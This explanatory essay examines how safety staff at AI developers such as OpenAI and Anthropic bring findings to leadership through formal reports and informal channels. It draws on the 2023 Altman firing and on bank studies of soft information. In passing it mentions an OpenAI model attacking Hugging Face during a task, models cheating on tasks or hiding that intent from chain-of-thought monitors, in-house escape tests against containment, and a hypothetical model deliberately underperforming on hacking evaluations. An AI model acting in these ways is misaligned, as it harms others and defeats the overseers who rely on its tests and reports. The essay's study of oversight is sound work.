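# Internal safety staff at AI developers and their informal channels to leadership

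## Who the safety staff are and how their findings reach leadership

AI developers, the companies that build large AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the risks of their own models. Leadership, meaning the executives and directors, decides whether to train or release a model and can stop or change that work. Leadership cannot read all the evidence, so safety staff have to tell them what they know. They do this through both formal channels (reports and committees set out in written rules) and informal channels (conversations, direct messages and personal trust).

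How well this works came under public scrutiny in 2026. In July, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI then paused some of its work on its most capable ("frontier") models, and its largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold in August. California later sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

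### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the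 Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI also has a second document, written for Californian and European regulators, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

AI developers commit to a good deal more in some safety frameworks than in others. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. For most companies, the researchers could not tell who had the final decision or a veto, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in detail. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less in practice.

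### The kinds of safety staff

Companies publish much more about the systems their safety staff run than about how the staff spend their days, so any account of their daily work is partly inference. Job titles also differ between companies, and one person may do two of the jobs below.

Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend, including when it could do otherwise undetected. Much of their material comes from training: test results from successive versions of a model, examples of cheating on tasks, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. They also measure how well that reasoning can serve as a warning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing it down. An alignment researcher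 might spend a week reading odd transcripts, building a test to reproduce the odd behaviour, and checking whether a change in training removed the behaviour or only the visible sign of it.

Dangerous-capability evaluators measure what a model could do if misused or acting on its own. They write test tasks in fields such as biology and hacking, run the model on them with suitable tools, and compare the results with the thresholds in the developer's safety framework. A low score is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have failed to draw it out. The evaluators know how hard they tried and how much time they had. In a review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations in its first year under a safety framework had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but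 it judged the resulting risk to be low.

Safeguards and monitoring engineers build the systems that block or flag dangerous use. Infosecurity Magazine reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring starts with classifiers, small models that sort activity into harmless and suspicious. Automated investigators then examine the model's reasoning and tool use in suspicious cases, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The engineers see the alerts, the false alarms and the cases the system missed. Those who monitor a released model also see what real users try to do with it, which evaluators do not.

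Security staff protect the model, especially its weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 included monitoring who opens the files, requiring more than one person to authorise access, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Security staff also have to consider that the intruder may be a colleague or the model itself. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has had teams of its strongest models try to escape its containment to test whether the barriers hold.

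Policy staff write the rules on permitted use, help draft the safety framework and deal with regulators. They depend on the other groups for facts. Companies do not always separate policy work from the other groups' work. OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety teams" that define the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, act against violations and pass what they learn back to the research teams.

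A release decision requires information from several of these teams. An evaluator may know that a model can write a working attack, while only a monitoring engineer knows that the filter meant to stop it fails on long conversations. Neither fact is alarming enough by itself to reach an executive, so someone has to put them together.

### From a test run to a release decision

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls, and ran more evaluations. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, the first of its models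 at that level.

Those announcements show where safety findings start and where they end up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's written procedures describe most of the steps in between.

Findings begin as transcripts. An evaluator gives the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and lets it try many times. Software records each attempt in full, including the model's reasoning, the commands it ran and their output. This produces so much text that nobody outside the team is likely to read it.

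The evaluation team then writes a summary, which probably removes more detail than any other step on the way to leadership. It reduces hundreds of attempts to a success rate, a few excerpts and a judgement about whether the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes test scores as only proxies for risk, which the company weighs together with other evidence, such as attacks on the model by human experts and the soundness of the tests themselves. At this stage the team chooses what the next reader will see but does not decide whether to release the model.

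Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, provides for a Risk Report that covers more than one team's results. In-house experts draft it, other employees comment on weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. Anthropic's first report under these rules runs to more than 100 pages, but space for any single finding is still limited because a Risk Report covers every model the company has released and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months rather than with each release, so the evidence on a significantly more capable new model goes into a separate analysis when that model comes out.

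At OpenAI, safety findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company who oversee the Preparedness Framework and recommend safeguards. The first version of that framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), assigned a Preparedness team to condense research, evaluations and monitoring into regular reports for the group. The group then condenses what it reads into a recommendation. Some findings may not reach the group, since OpenAI wrote in November 2026 only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with it.

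Google DeepMind has review councils for similar work. The February 2025 version of its framework lists the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that review and approve the company's response when a model comes near a threshold. Anthropic's procedure has no committee at this stage. The Risk Report goes from its drafters to the executives with the internal comments attached, so executives can in principle see where colleagues disagreed with the draft.

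Executives make the decision. At OpenAI, leadership approves or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The company also records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy and approves training and release decisions under it. By this stage the finding has been written up at least twice, and the people who decide may never have seen a transcript.

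The board is involved last, mostly for oversight. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the company's safety decisions. Anthropic has a board and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are outside management, help choose the directors and receive regular briefings on risk. Anthropic's board and the Trust receive the Risk Report, the internal comments and the decision after executives have approved the report. But they must approve the report too if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk already posed by other companies' models. These formal roles don't fully show who can stop a release.

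A model may go through such a route more than once. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a still earlier check, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier model continues with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success.

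Some findings arise outside planned tests. Under OpenAI's incident rules, a possible safety incident can come to light through automated monitoring, a user complaint, a press call or "employee escalation", in which a staff member raises the matter. Responders then judge how severe it is and notify the teams concerned. This route is quicker, but it works only when a person or system recognises an event as a possible incident.

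### Two meanings of "embedded"

People in this field use "embedded" in two ways. Here, embedded safety staff are employees of the developer who work inside the teams that build or ship a model, rather than in a separate safety unit. They hear about problems early, and they usually share a manager with the people whose work they check. The choice between embedded staff and a separate unit is a current issue at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

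An embedded assessor works for an outside organisation and spends a period inside the developer to check its safety claims. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These assessors expect to publish what they find, within the limits of their agreements. The distinction between them and the company's own safety staff is not always sharp. Goodfire will help to analyse and debug models during training, and ITPro reported that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so part of its job looks much like that of the safety staff.

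An evaluator who reads a worrying transcript might message an executive the same evening, without writing a report or going through a committee. Informal channels like this are not part of the written route from transcript to board, but they change who hears what, and when. They raise the questions of how informal and formal channels differ, what information each loses on the way up, what safety staff need to see if leadership depends on what they notice, and which decisions, if any, those staff should make.

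## What separates an informal channel from a formal one

A safety committee that receives a warning in a report has rules about what happens next, while an executive who receives the same warning in a direct message may have none. Five questions help distinguish formal channels from informal ones.

Whether a channel is formal depends on five things: whether written rules describe it, whether anyone keeps a record, whether the recipient must answer, whether the sender has protection such as anonymity or a ban on retaliation, and whether anyone can use it or only people with connections. Written rules let a new employee find out where to send a concern. Records let other people check later what leadership knew, and when. Without a duty to answer, an executive can read a warning and do nothing without breaking a rule.

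A channel is formal if it has written rules, a record is kept and someone has a duty to respond. Formality doesn't determine whether a channel is safe to use or who can use it. A formal channel can be risky, and an informal one can be open to everybody. Companies differ, so the table shows what is typical.

| Channel | Written route? | Record? | Must the recipient answer? | Sender protected? | Who can use it? |
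|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a manager | Yes, the reporting line | Often | Rarely by rule, usually by custom | Weakly, since the manager also assesses the sender | Every employee, but only with their own manager |
| Committee paper | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually with a decision | Partly, since writing it is the sender's job | People with the right to submit papers |
| Anonymous hotline | Yes | Yes | Usually someone must look into it | Yes, unless the details give the sender away | Anyone |
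| All-staff Slack thread | Rarely | Yes, until someone deletes it | No, but everyone sees a silence | No, apart from safety in numbers | Any employee |
| Direct message to the chief executive | Rarely | Yes, but few people can see it | No | No | Anyone in theory, mostly people the chief executive knows |
| Hallway talk with a director | No | No | No | No | People who meet directors |
| Open letter | No | Yes, in public | No, but publicity adds pressure | Only by numbers or by law | Anyone who can gather signatures |

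Few of these channels are purely formal or informal. A weekly meeting with a manager is part of the reporting line, but it may leave almost no written record. A Slack thread leaves a better record than many committees keep, but nobody has to act on it. If a chief executive announces that any employee may write to him about safety, he still has no duty to answer. Channels also change as people use them. A committee member who asks an evaluator over lunch what a paper left out is acting outside the formal process, but recording the answer in the minutes makes it part of that process.

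### Reporting, whistleblowing, leaking and lobbying

Informal reporting means telling someone inside the company about a possible risk or failure without following a written procedure. Whistleblowing depends on what is reported. A whistleblower reports conduct they believe is illegal, dangerous or dishonest to someone inside or outside the company who may be able to stop it. An employee who tells a director privately that managers skipped a required safety review is doing both. An evaluator who tells the same director that the tests seemed too easy isn't accusing anyone, and whistleblower laws may not cover her.

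Leaking means giving confidential information to outsiders without permission. A journalist cannot delay a release, so a leak to one works through publicity. Informal reporting stays inside the company and goes to people who can act on it. An all-staff thread is a borderline case, because a message that thousands of people can read may well leak.

Lobbying for a project relies on the same personal access. A researcher who catches the chief executive after a meeting to ask for more computing power wants a decision that favours her team. Safety staff lobby too, because a request for two more weeks of testing is both a warning and a bid for resources. An executive can often tell how much of each it is by asking what evidence would make the sender withdraw it.

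### The GPT-4 test in India

Before GPT-4's release in 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review uses of the model. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Microsoft had tested the unreleased model in India without the safety board's approval. According to Windows Central's summary of her article, an employee told one of OpenAI's independent directors about the test after a board meeting that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended without mentioning it. TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a digest of Hagey's account, places the conversation in a hallway after a six-hour meeting.

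These articles all draw on Hagey, so they count as one source, but they differ on who was to blame. Windows Central attributes the release of the test to Microsoft. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, faults Altman for not telling the board. A more hostile commentator, thezvi, writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to go ahead. A director who heard only that someone had skipped the review could not have known which version was right. Altman's silence at the meeting also does not prove that he already knew.

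The employee did tell the director the most important fact, that a test had gone ahead without approval. A hallway conversation is good enough for a fact like that, because it takes one sentence to state and the director can check it afterwards. It would be a poor way to explain an ambiguous test result. Because the conversation itself left no record, outsiders cannot tell how much the employee knew firsthand, or how the story changed as the directors repeated it.

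The formal channel seems to have failed because the directors depended on management for news of the company. Nobody else appears to have had a duty to tell them when a test skipped its review. Two former directors described the wider problem in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI over the company's nonprofit mission. Helen Toner testified that directors were routinely not told about major developments and learned of ChatGPT's launch on social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Tasha McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony does not mention India, so it supports only the general complaint.

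A formal review process can give directors definite decisions to check. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later found that it had approved only one. But directors can only check what they know to ask about, and the independent directors apparently did not know about the test in India until the employee spoke up.

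Asked at the trial whether he was trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", and he conceded that he had not told the truth at times in his life, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The suit was about OpenAI's shift away from its original mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told the directors about safety reviews.

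### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

Before the board fired Altman in November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director himself, sent a 52-page memo about Altman to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. He described the memo under oath on 1 October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* contains part of that testimony. He had discussed Altman's conduct with the three directors, and they asked him for supporting screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots he used came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and he thought the directors should dismiss Altman.

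The memo was partly formal and partly informal. Sutskever wrote it for fellow directors at their request, but he did not describe following any written procedure. It was a long record, which he sent as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. It survived and became a court exhibit. He did not send it to Altman, who he believed would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". Few employees could have used this route, since most are not directors and do not have the chief technology officer's screenshots.

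Sutskever said he wanted to paint a picture from many small pieces of evidence, and such a memo is well suited to that. Dozens of contradictory messages from a chief executive might suggest a habit, even if any one of them would look trivial in a committee paper. The directors also got material from Murati that she might not have brought to a full board meeting. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, when Murati complained to Altman about his management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board.

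But much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated Murati's claim about why Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had left an earlier employer, and did not ask Brockman. He testified that he had not thought to check because he fully believed what Murati told him.

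One of the claims, separate from the India test, directly concerned a safety review. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought that GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, had to go through the safety board. In 2023 Sutskever thought he knew Altman's position on the review, but only through "secondhand knowledge", and by 2025 he said he did not know whether the model had gone through it. Murati has since testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati's testimony is a first-hand account of what Altman said, whereas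 the directors had the claim from Sutskever, who had not spoken to Kwon.

Musk's lawyers also asked David Schizer, a paid expert on nonprofit governance, about GPT-4 Turbo. He told the jury that a board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely tells others that it needs none, even if the model turns out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra notes that he was assuming the lawyers could prove those facts.

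Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and was waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. According to thezvi, he began looking to replace Altman after Altman promised both him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could set the direction of research. His claims may still be true, but the directors were reading a case for dismissal written by someone with a stake in it. He suggested people for the directors to talk to, but did not know whether they did. He later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

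The need to protect a source then made the decision hard to defend. Publicly, the board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. According to thezvi, the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, but they did not explain the firing even to her when they asked her to become interim chief executive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the directors "could have explained to me what are the incidents", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. More than 500 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, as Windows Central reported, and the board reinstated him within days. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, and the directors, who had heard a great deal from two executives, had perhaps not heard enough from other employees.

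The complaints did not go to the full board because Altman and Brockman both sat on it and would have received any formal paper accusing them. (Sutskever wrote a separate memo about Brockman.) This failure differs from the one in the India case, where the directors had no reliable source of information outside management. In 2023 they had sources, but the board that should have heard them included the people accused.

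Accounts of that month conflict, including sworn testimony. Sutskever testified that the other directors were more supportive than he was of a proposed merger with Anthropic after the firing. Toner publicly called his account false, according to Marketing AI Institute. People also disagree about whether the firing had much to do with safety. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said a later review found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. Thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, attributes the firing to ordinary misconduct. The memo is therefore better evidence of how directors hear about an executive's behaviour than of how they would hear about a dangerous test result.

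### The case for informal channels

Both episodes mainly support the argument that an informal channel can still work when the person who controls the formal one is the problem. A chief executive who controls the board's papers can keep a skipped review out of them, but cannot easily keep every employee away from every director. A hotline that reports to independent directors would be better, because it could do the same job while keeping a record and giving the sender some protection. But someone has to set it up in advance, and staff have to trust it.

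Speed is a weaker argument for informal channels than it seems, because a company can write fast formal procedures too. OpenAI, for instance, went public about Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion. A message takes a minute to send, while a committee may not meet for a week, and a training run continues in the meantime. If staff have to message an executive because the official route is too slow for an urgent warning, the company should welcome the message and also fix the route.

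Candour is hard to write into a procedure, because people will tell a trusted colleague things they would not sign, especially about someone senior. They may also be unfair to colleagues who are not there to reply. How much private talk adds depends on the subject. It may be the only way to learn whether a manager pressured an evaluator to soften a finding, but it adds less on whether a model can write a working attack, since someone can run that test again.

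Informal channels also suit early doubts, before anyone has a finding to report. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 from outside OpenAI before its release, sensed that the company's staff did not see in the model what he saw. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* he recalls that he was confused, asked whether there was a safety review process he could join, and became part of the "Red Team", the group that probed the model for dangerous behaviour. When he still had worries, the people he consulted advised him to talk to a director before going outside the company. He now thinks the mismatch arose because most staff were not yet using AI intensively. An impression like his is easier to raise in conversation than on an incident form, which has no obvious place for it. However, executives who invite every half-formed doubt will receive more than they can follow up,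 and may end up listening mainly to people whose judgement they already trust.

A conversation also lets the recipient ask questions. In 2023 the independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots, which gave them evidence to examine rather than a general complaint. A committee can ask questions about a paper too, but the person presenting it may not have run the tests, and written reports may have lost some of the detail. The advantage of a conversation also depends on what the recipient asks. As far as Sutskever knew, no director spoke to Peter Welinder, whom he had named in the memo as a witness.

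### The case against them

Informal channels have no built-in bias towards safety. According to thezvi, Brockman reported to Murati but went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. An evaluator who skips her manager to warn the chief executive does much the same thing for a different reason. Both benefit from knowing the chief executive, and a company under commercial pressure may have more well-connected people who want to ship a model than who want to delay it. Leadership can make it easier to send a warning by holding open hours or promising to read every message from safety staff, but this does not give a junior evaluator's message the same weight as an old friend's.

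Without a record, an executive who hears bad news only in conversation can also later deny being told, or say that he understood it differently. Private conversations also make it easier to give different people different versions. Murati testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. She also testified that she had wanted him to stay, so her complaint was not simply an argument for dismissing him.

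The recipient of an informal warning can write a short, dated note of the concern, leave out the sender's name, and give it to a second person who is responsible for that kind of risk. The warning then no longer depends on one person's memory or goodwill. Defenders of informal channels argue that a record would destroy the candour that makes them useful. They are partly right, and even an unnamed note reduces the sender's privacy if only a few people could have known the facts.

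One-sided accounts do less harm if the recipient treats them as leads. Sutskever came to this view himself, testifying that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". But people often use informal channels when they are in a hurry or need secrecy, and haste and secrecy both make investigation harder. Directors who cannot reveal that they have a complaint can hardly interview everyone named in it. They can at least ask the sender which parts are first-hand.

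Informal channels also depend on particular people, so a channel can disappear when one person changes jobs. Toner and McCauley left the board after Altman's return, and Sutskever resigned from the company in 2024. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience". An employee who had known which director to approach might now have nobody to go to. Formal structures can be closed too, and at the end of 2024 Campbell learned that OpenAI was going to dissolve her team, AGI Readiness. But someone has to decide to close a team or abolish a written procedure, and the staff are likely to notice. Staff who rely on an informal channel may find out that it is gone only when they next have something urgent to say.

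## Whether formal reports lose what staff know

Losing an informal channel does little harm if leadership already gets the same information from reports. People who defend informal contact between safety staff and executives usually think that it does not. Their argument has four steps:

1. Safety staff know things that matter to a decision and that their reports leave out.
2. Formal channels pass on only what is in the reports.
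3. Informal contact passes on some of the rest.
4. Executives decide better when they have this extra information.

Each step of this argument can fail, even though it sounds like common sense. The most detailed evidence comes from banks and the loss of a space shuttle, so applying it to AI developers takes some guesswork.

### What an evaluator may know but not report

Suppose an evaluator runs a new model 400 times on a set of hacking tasks. The developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards if the model succeeds more than 20% of the time. It succeeds in 48 attempts, or 12%. In six of the failed attempts, the model finds the flaw it needs but then stops and gives a poor reason for stopping. The scoring form's only options are success, failure, refusal and software error, so she marks all six as failures.

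Counting the six as successes would raise the score only to 13.5%, but she worries that the model stopped on purpose. If it did, it may have done the same in other failed attempts where she noticed nothing, and the 12% would be a poor measure of what the model can do.

Some of what she knows is tacit, meaning that she cannot fully put it into words. She has read thousands of transcripts, and these six feel different from ordinary failures, but she can't say exactly how. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that most people can pick out a face from a million others without being able to explain how. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* explains that he thought scientists rely on the same sort of knowledge when they follow a hunch, which they may be unable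 to state formally.

Polanyi's point does not make every hunch knowledge. Someone who claims to know a face can try to pick it out of a crowd, and the evaluator's impression can be tested in a similar way. A colleague could mix the six transcripts with thirty ordinary failures, remove the labels and ask another experienced evaluator to find the odd ones. If the second evaluator picks out most of the six, the impression probably reflects a real, though possibly harmless, feature of the transcripts, even if neither evaluator can describe it.

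The evaluator also knows things that she could easily write down but that the form has no place for, such as that she ran out of time to repeat the six attempts with different instructions. Anthropic later admitted that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, which is the same kind of fact and one that an evaluator can record in a line.

Finally, she may withhold something. She might think her manager set the deadline too early for anyone to find such a problem, but not say so because she fears the consequences or expects nobody to act.

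A company needs a different remedy for each of these. An extra box on the form is enough to report the missing repeat runs. It helps much less with her impression of the transcripts, because she would write "these look odd" and the next reader would not know what to make of it. Someone with influence over the decision, or an expert the executives trust, has to read the transcripts with her. Neither remedy will get her to criticise her manager. For that, she needs protection or a recipient outside the reporting line. An executive who holds open office hours may therefore hear many hunches from confident staff but learn nothing about the deadline.

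A sceptic could reply that a worry that gets lost when staff write it down was probably a bad one. Writing does expose weak reasoning. When the evaluator writes up her concern, she may notice that four of the six attempts simply hit a step limit. In conversation, she might never have checked, and a sympathetic executive might not have asked.

There is good reason to make safety staff write something, but how much a report captures depends on what the form requires. If every entry has to be a finding with an explanation, a staff member will leave out an honest "I don't know why this looks wrong". A form can instead ask for unexplained observations, with the transcripts attached. That would capture most of the unwritten information and give a reader at least a starting point for what staff can't easily put into words. Staff plausibly know more than they report, but a developer with a poor form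 will overestimate how much of that knowledge can only be shared in conversation.

### How a caveat disappears

Even if the evaluator writes her worry down, it may not reach leadership. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958), a founding text of organisation theory, calls the reason "uncertainty absorption", which happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next reader cannot see how strong the evidence was and mostly has to decide whether to trust the sender.

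In the example, the evaluation team writes that the model succeeded in 12% of attempts. The paper for the safety committee says that the model is below the threshold, and the committee then advises the executives that the model needs no new safeguards. Each statement follows reasonably from the one before, and nobody has lied or made an obvious mistake. But the executives read a firm conclusion that rests on a number the evaluator did not quite believe.

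Some of this is unavoidable, and intermediate layers can also add something. *Horizontal or Vertical?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a company whose managers have limited attention, in which middle managers can combine signals from several sources well. At an AI developer, that could mean connecting the six odd transcripts with a monitoring engineer's report of similar behaviour. But the model sets aside conflicts of interest, so it describes middle managers who want to pass on the truth. A manager whose bonus depends on the release date may combine the signals less well.

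A company can lose most of the caveats in its reports even if everyone who summarizes them is honest and fairly careful. Suppose each summarizer has a 70% chance of keeping a caveat, whatever the others do. The caveat then has about a 34% chance of surviving three summaries (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Removing one summary raises that to 49%. These percentages are invented, and a real caveat's chances would depend on how alarming it sounds and who reads it.

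### Soft information in banks

Economists have studied the same problem in lending. A loan officer who visits a business may become convinced that its owner is honest and competent. She can tell her boss, but the boss can't verify it. Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, calls information "soft" if people cannot credibly pass it on. He argues that small firms with a single manager make better use of soft information, because the person who gathers it also makes the decisions. Large hierarchies do better when employees can easily "harden" information into something others can rely on, such as audited accounts. Lending to small businesses falls sharply after large banks buy small ones, which Stein notes is what his theory would predict if such lending relies heavily on soft information.

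In Stein's theory, part of the loss happens before anyone writes a report, because an employee who expects her boss to overrule or ignore her impressions has less reason to form them carefully. An earlier version of Skrastins and Vig's paper on Indian banking supports this. When branches could approve loans they had once sent to a regional office, they made more of these loans and gathered more soft information about them.

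At an AI developer, an evaluator who learns that only the score matters may stop reading transcripts closely. If an executive later invites her to speak frankly, she won't be able to mention the odd transcripts because she never looked for them. Informal contact helps only if staff know in advance that someone will listen. Giving evaluators the authority to order another round of tests might work better, since they would then have a reason to look for problems that justify one.

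The most useful test of these ideas comes from a large multinational bank in Argentina. *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) examined the files of all 424 of its corporate borrowers in 1998. For each firm, one of 26 loan officers collected audited figures, such as profits and debts, and visited the premises. The officer then scored the firm from 1 to 7 on subjective qualities, including how professional its managers were and how decisively they could act. The bank's manual defined the scores. For example, one grade for professionalism required professional managers "At Some Key Positions" and a higher one required them at all key positions.

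Depending on the firm, the person who approved the loan worked at one of five levels, from the loan officer up to executives at headquarters or abroad. The researchers could therefore compare how approvers at different levels reacted to the same kind of information.

Approvers at the upper three levels gave subjective scores much less weight than those at the lower two did, and gave the audited figures more. An increase of a hundredth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) in a firm's subjective score brought it about 0.7% less credit from an upper-level approver than from a lower-level one. The same increase in the objective score brought about 0.8% more. The drop in weight was larger for the more subjective items, such as professionalism, than for items a reader could partly check, such as the firm's access to other lenders.

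The bank sent large and risky borrowers to higher-level approvers, and this difference between firms could explain the result. But fixed rules in the credit manual set the approval level before the loan officer gathered the detailed information, so officers could not choose who would read their scores. The rules also had sharp cut-offs, which let the researchers compare firms while allowing for size, credit history and the other features that the rules used. The result also held when they compared only firms that the same loan officer had assessed. This is good evidence for one bank in one year. The files did not include rejected applications, so the study does not cover firms that a distant approver turned down entirely.

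In the study, distant approvers gave little weight to subjective scores even though the scores were in the file, on a standard scale with written definitions. Adding more to the file may therefore not fix the problem that defenders of informal contact describe, which is that formal channels pass on only what the file contains.

Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) found something similar at a large European bank, where staff could add soft information to a credit score at several points. The score did not remove the barriers to passing on such information at a distance. Firms that applied through distant branches received less credit than others with the same score.

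This is a reason for AI developers not to add a box to the form asking the evaluator to rate her own concern from 1 to 7. Executives who do not know her may treat a 6 much as the distant bankers treated a high mark for professionalism. Attaching the six transcripts is more promising, because a sceptical reader can inspect them and order another test. In Stein's terms, the transcripts turn only part of her worry into hard information, since a reader without her experience may see nothing strange in them.

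Leaders may also receive a caveat intact but not act on it because nobody has decided what should follow from it. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of research on systems built on language models, found little guidance on how uncertainty in audit records should affect the conditions for deploying such a system. A safety framework that specifies what happens at a score of 20% should also specify what happens at 12% when the evaluator doubts the test. For example, it could require the developer to repeat the test before release.

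### What a conversation adds

The Argentine data also contain the best evidence that personal contact helps. The weight that approvers gave to subjective scores fell abruptly between Levels 2 and 3, rather than declining steadily from one level to the next. Approvers at Level 2 always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, and those at Levels 4 and 5 never did. At Level 3, the approver worked in the loan officer's branch for 17 firms and elsewhere for 37. The Level 3 approvers in the same branch gave the subjective scores much more weight than those elsewhere, although they all held the same rank.

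Liberti and Mian think that people learn to interpret one another's judgements when they meet often. An approver who knows that a colleague rarely gives a 5 will take a 5 seriously. They also found that scores from officers with at least seven years at the bank lost less weight higher up, which fits the same explanation. That result is shaky, because it loses statistical significance if "experienced" means above the median of six years. The comparison within Level 3 covers too few firms for the controls that the researchers used in their main tests. Nobody recorded any conversations, so the researchers inferred the role of contact from where people sat.

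If the inference is right, the number of management layers matters less than whether people know each other. An evaluator who works down the corridor from the executives may lose less of what they know in a formal report than a branch officer whose approver was in another country. Approvers in the same branch as the loan officer also had the full written file, and their contact with the officer helped them read it. This supports discussing written reports more than it supports replacing them with conversation.

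A conversation can also clarify what information means. Daft and Lengel (1986) argued that a major problem for managers is a lack of clarity, more than a lack of data. An executive who does not understand why the six transcripts matter gains nothing from sixty more. Asking the evaluator what an ordinary failure looks like may not put tacit information into words, but it can show the executive what would settle the matter.

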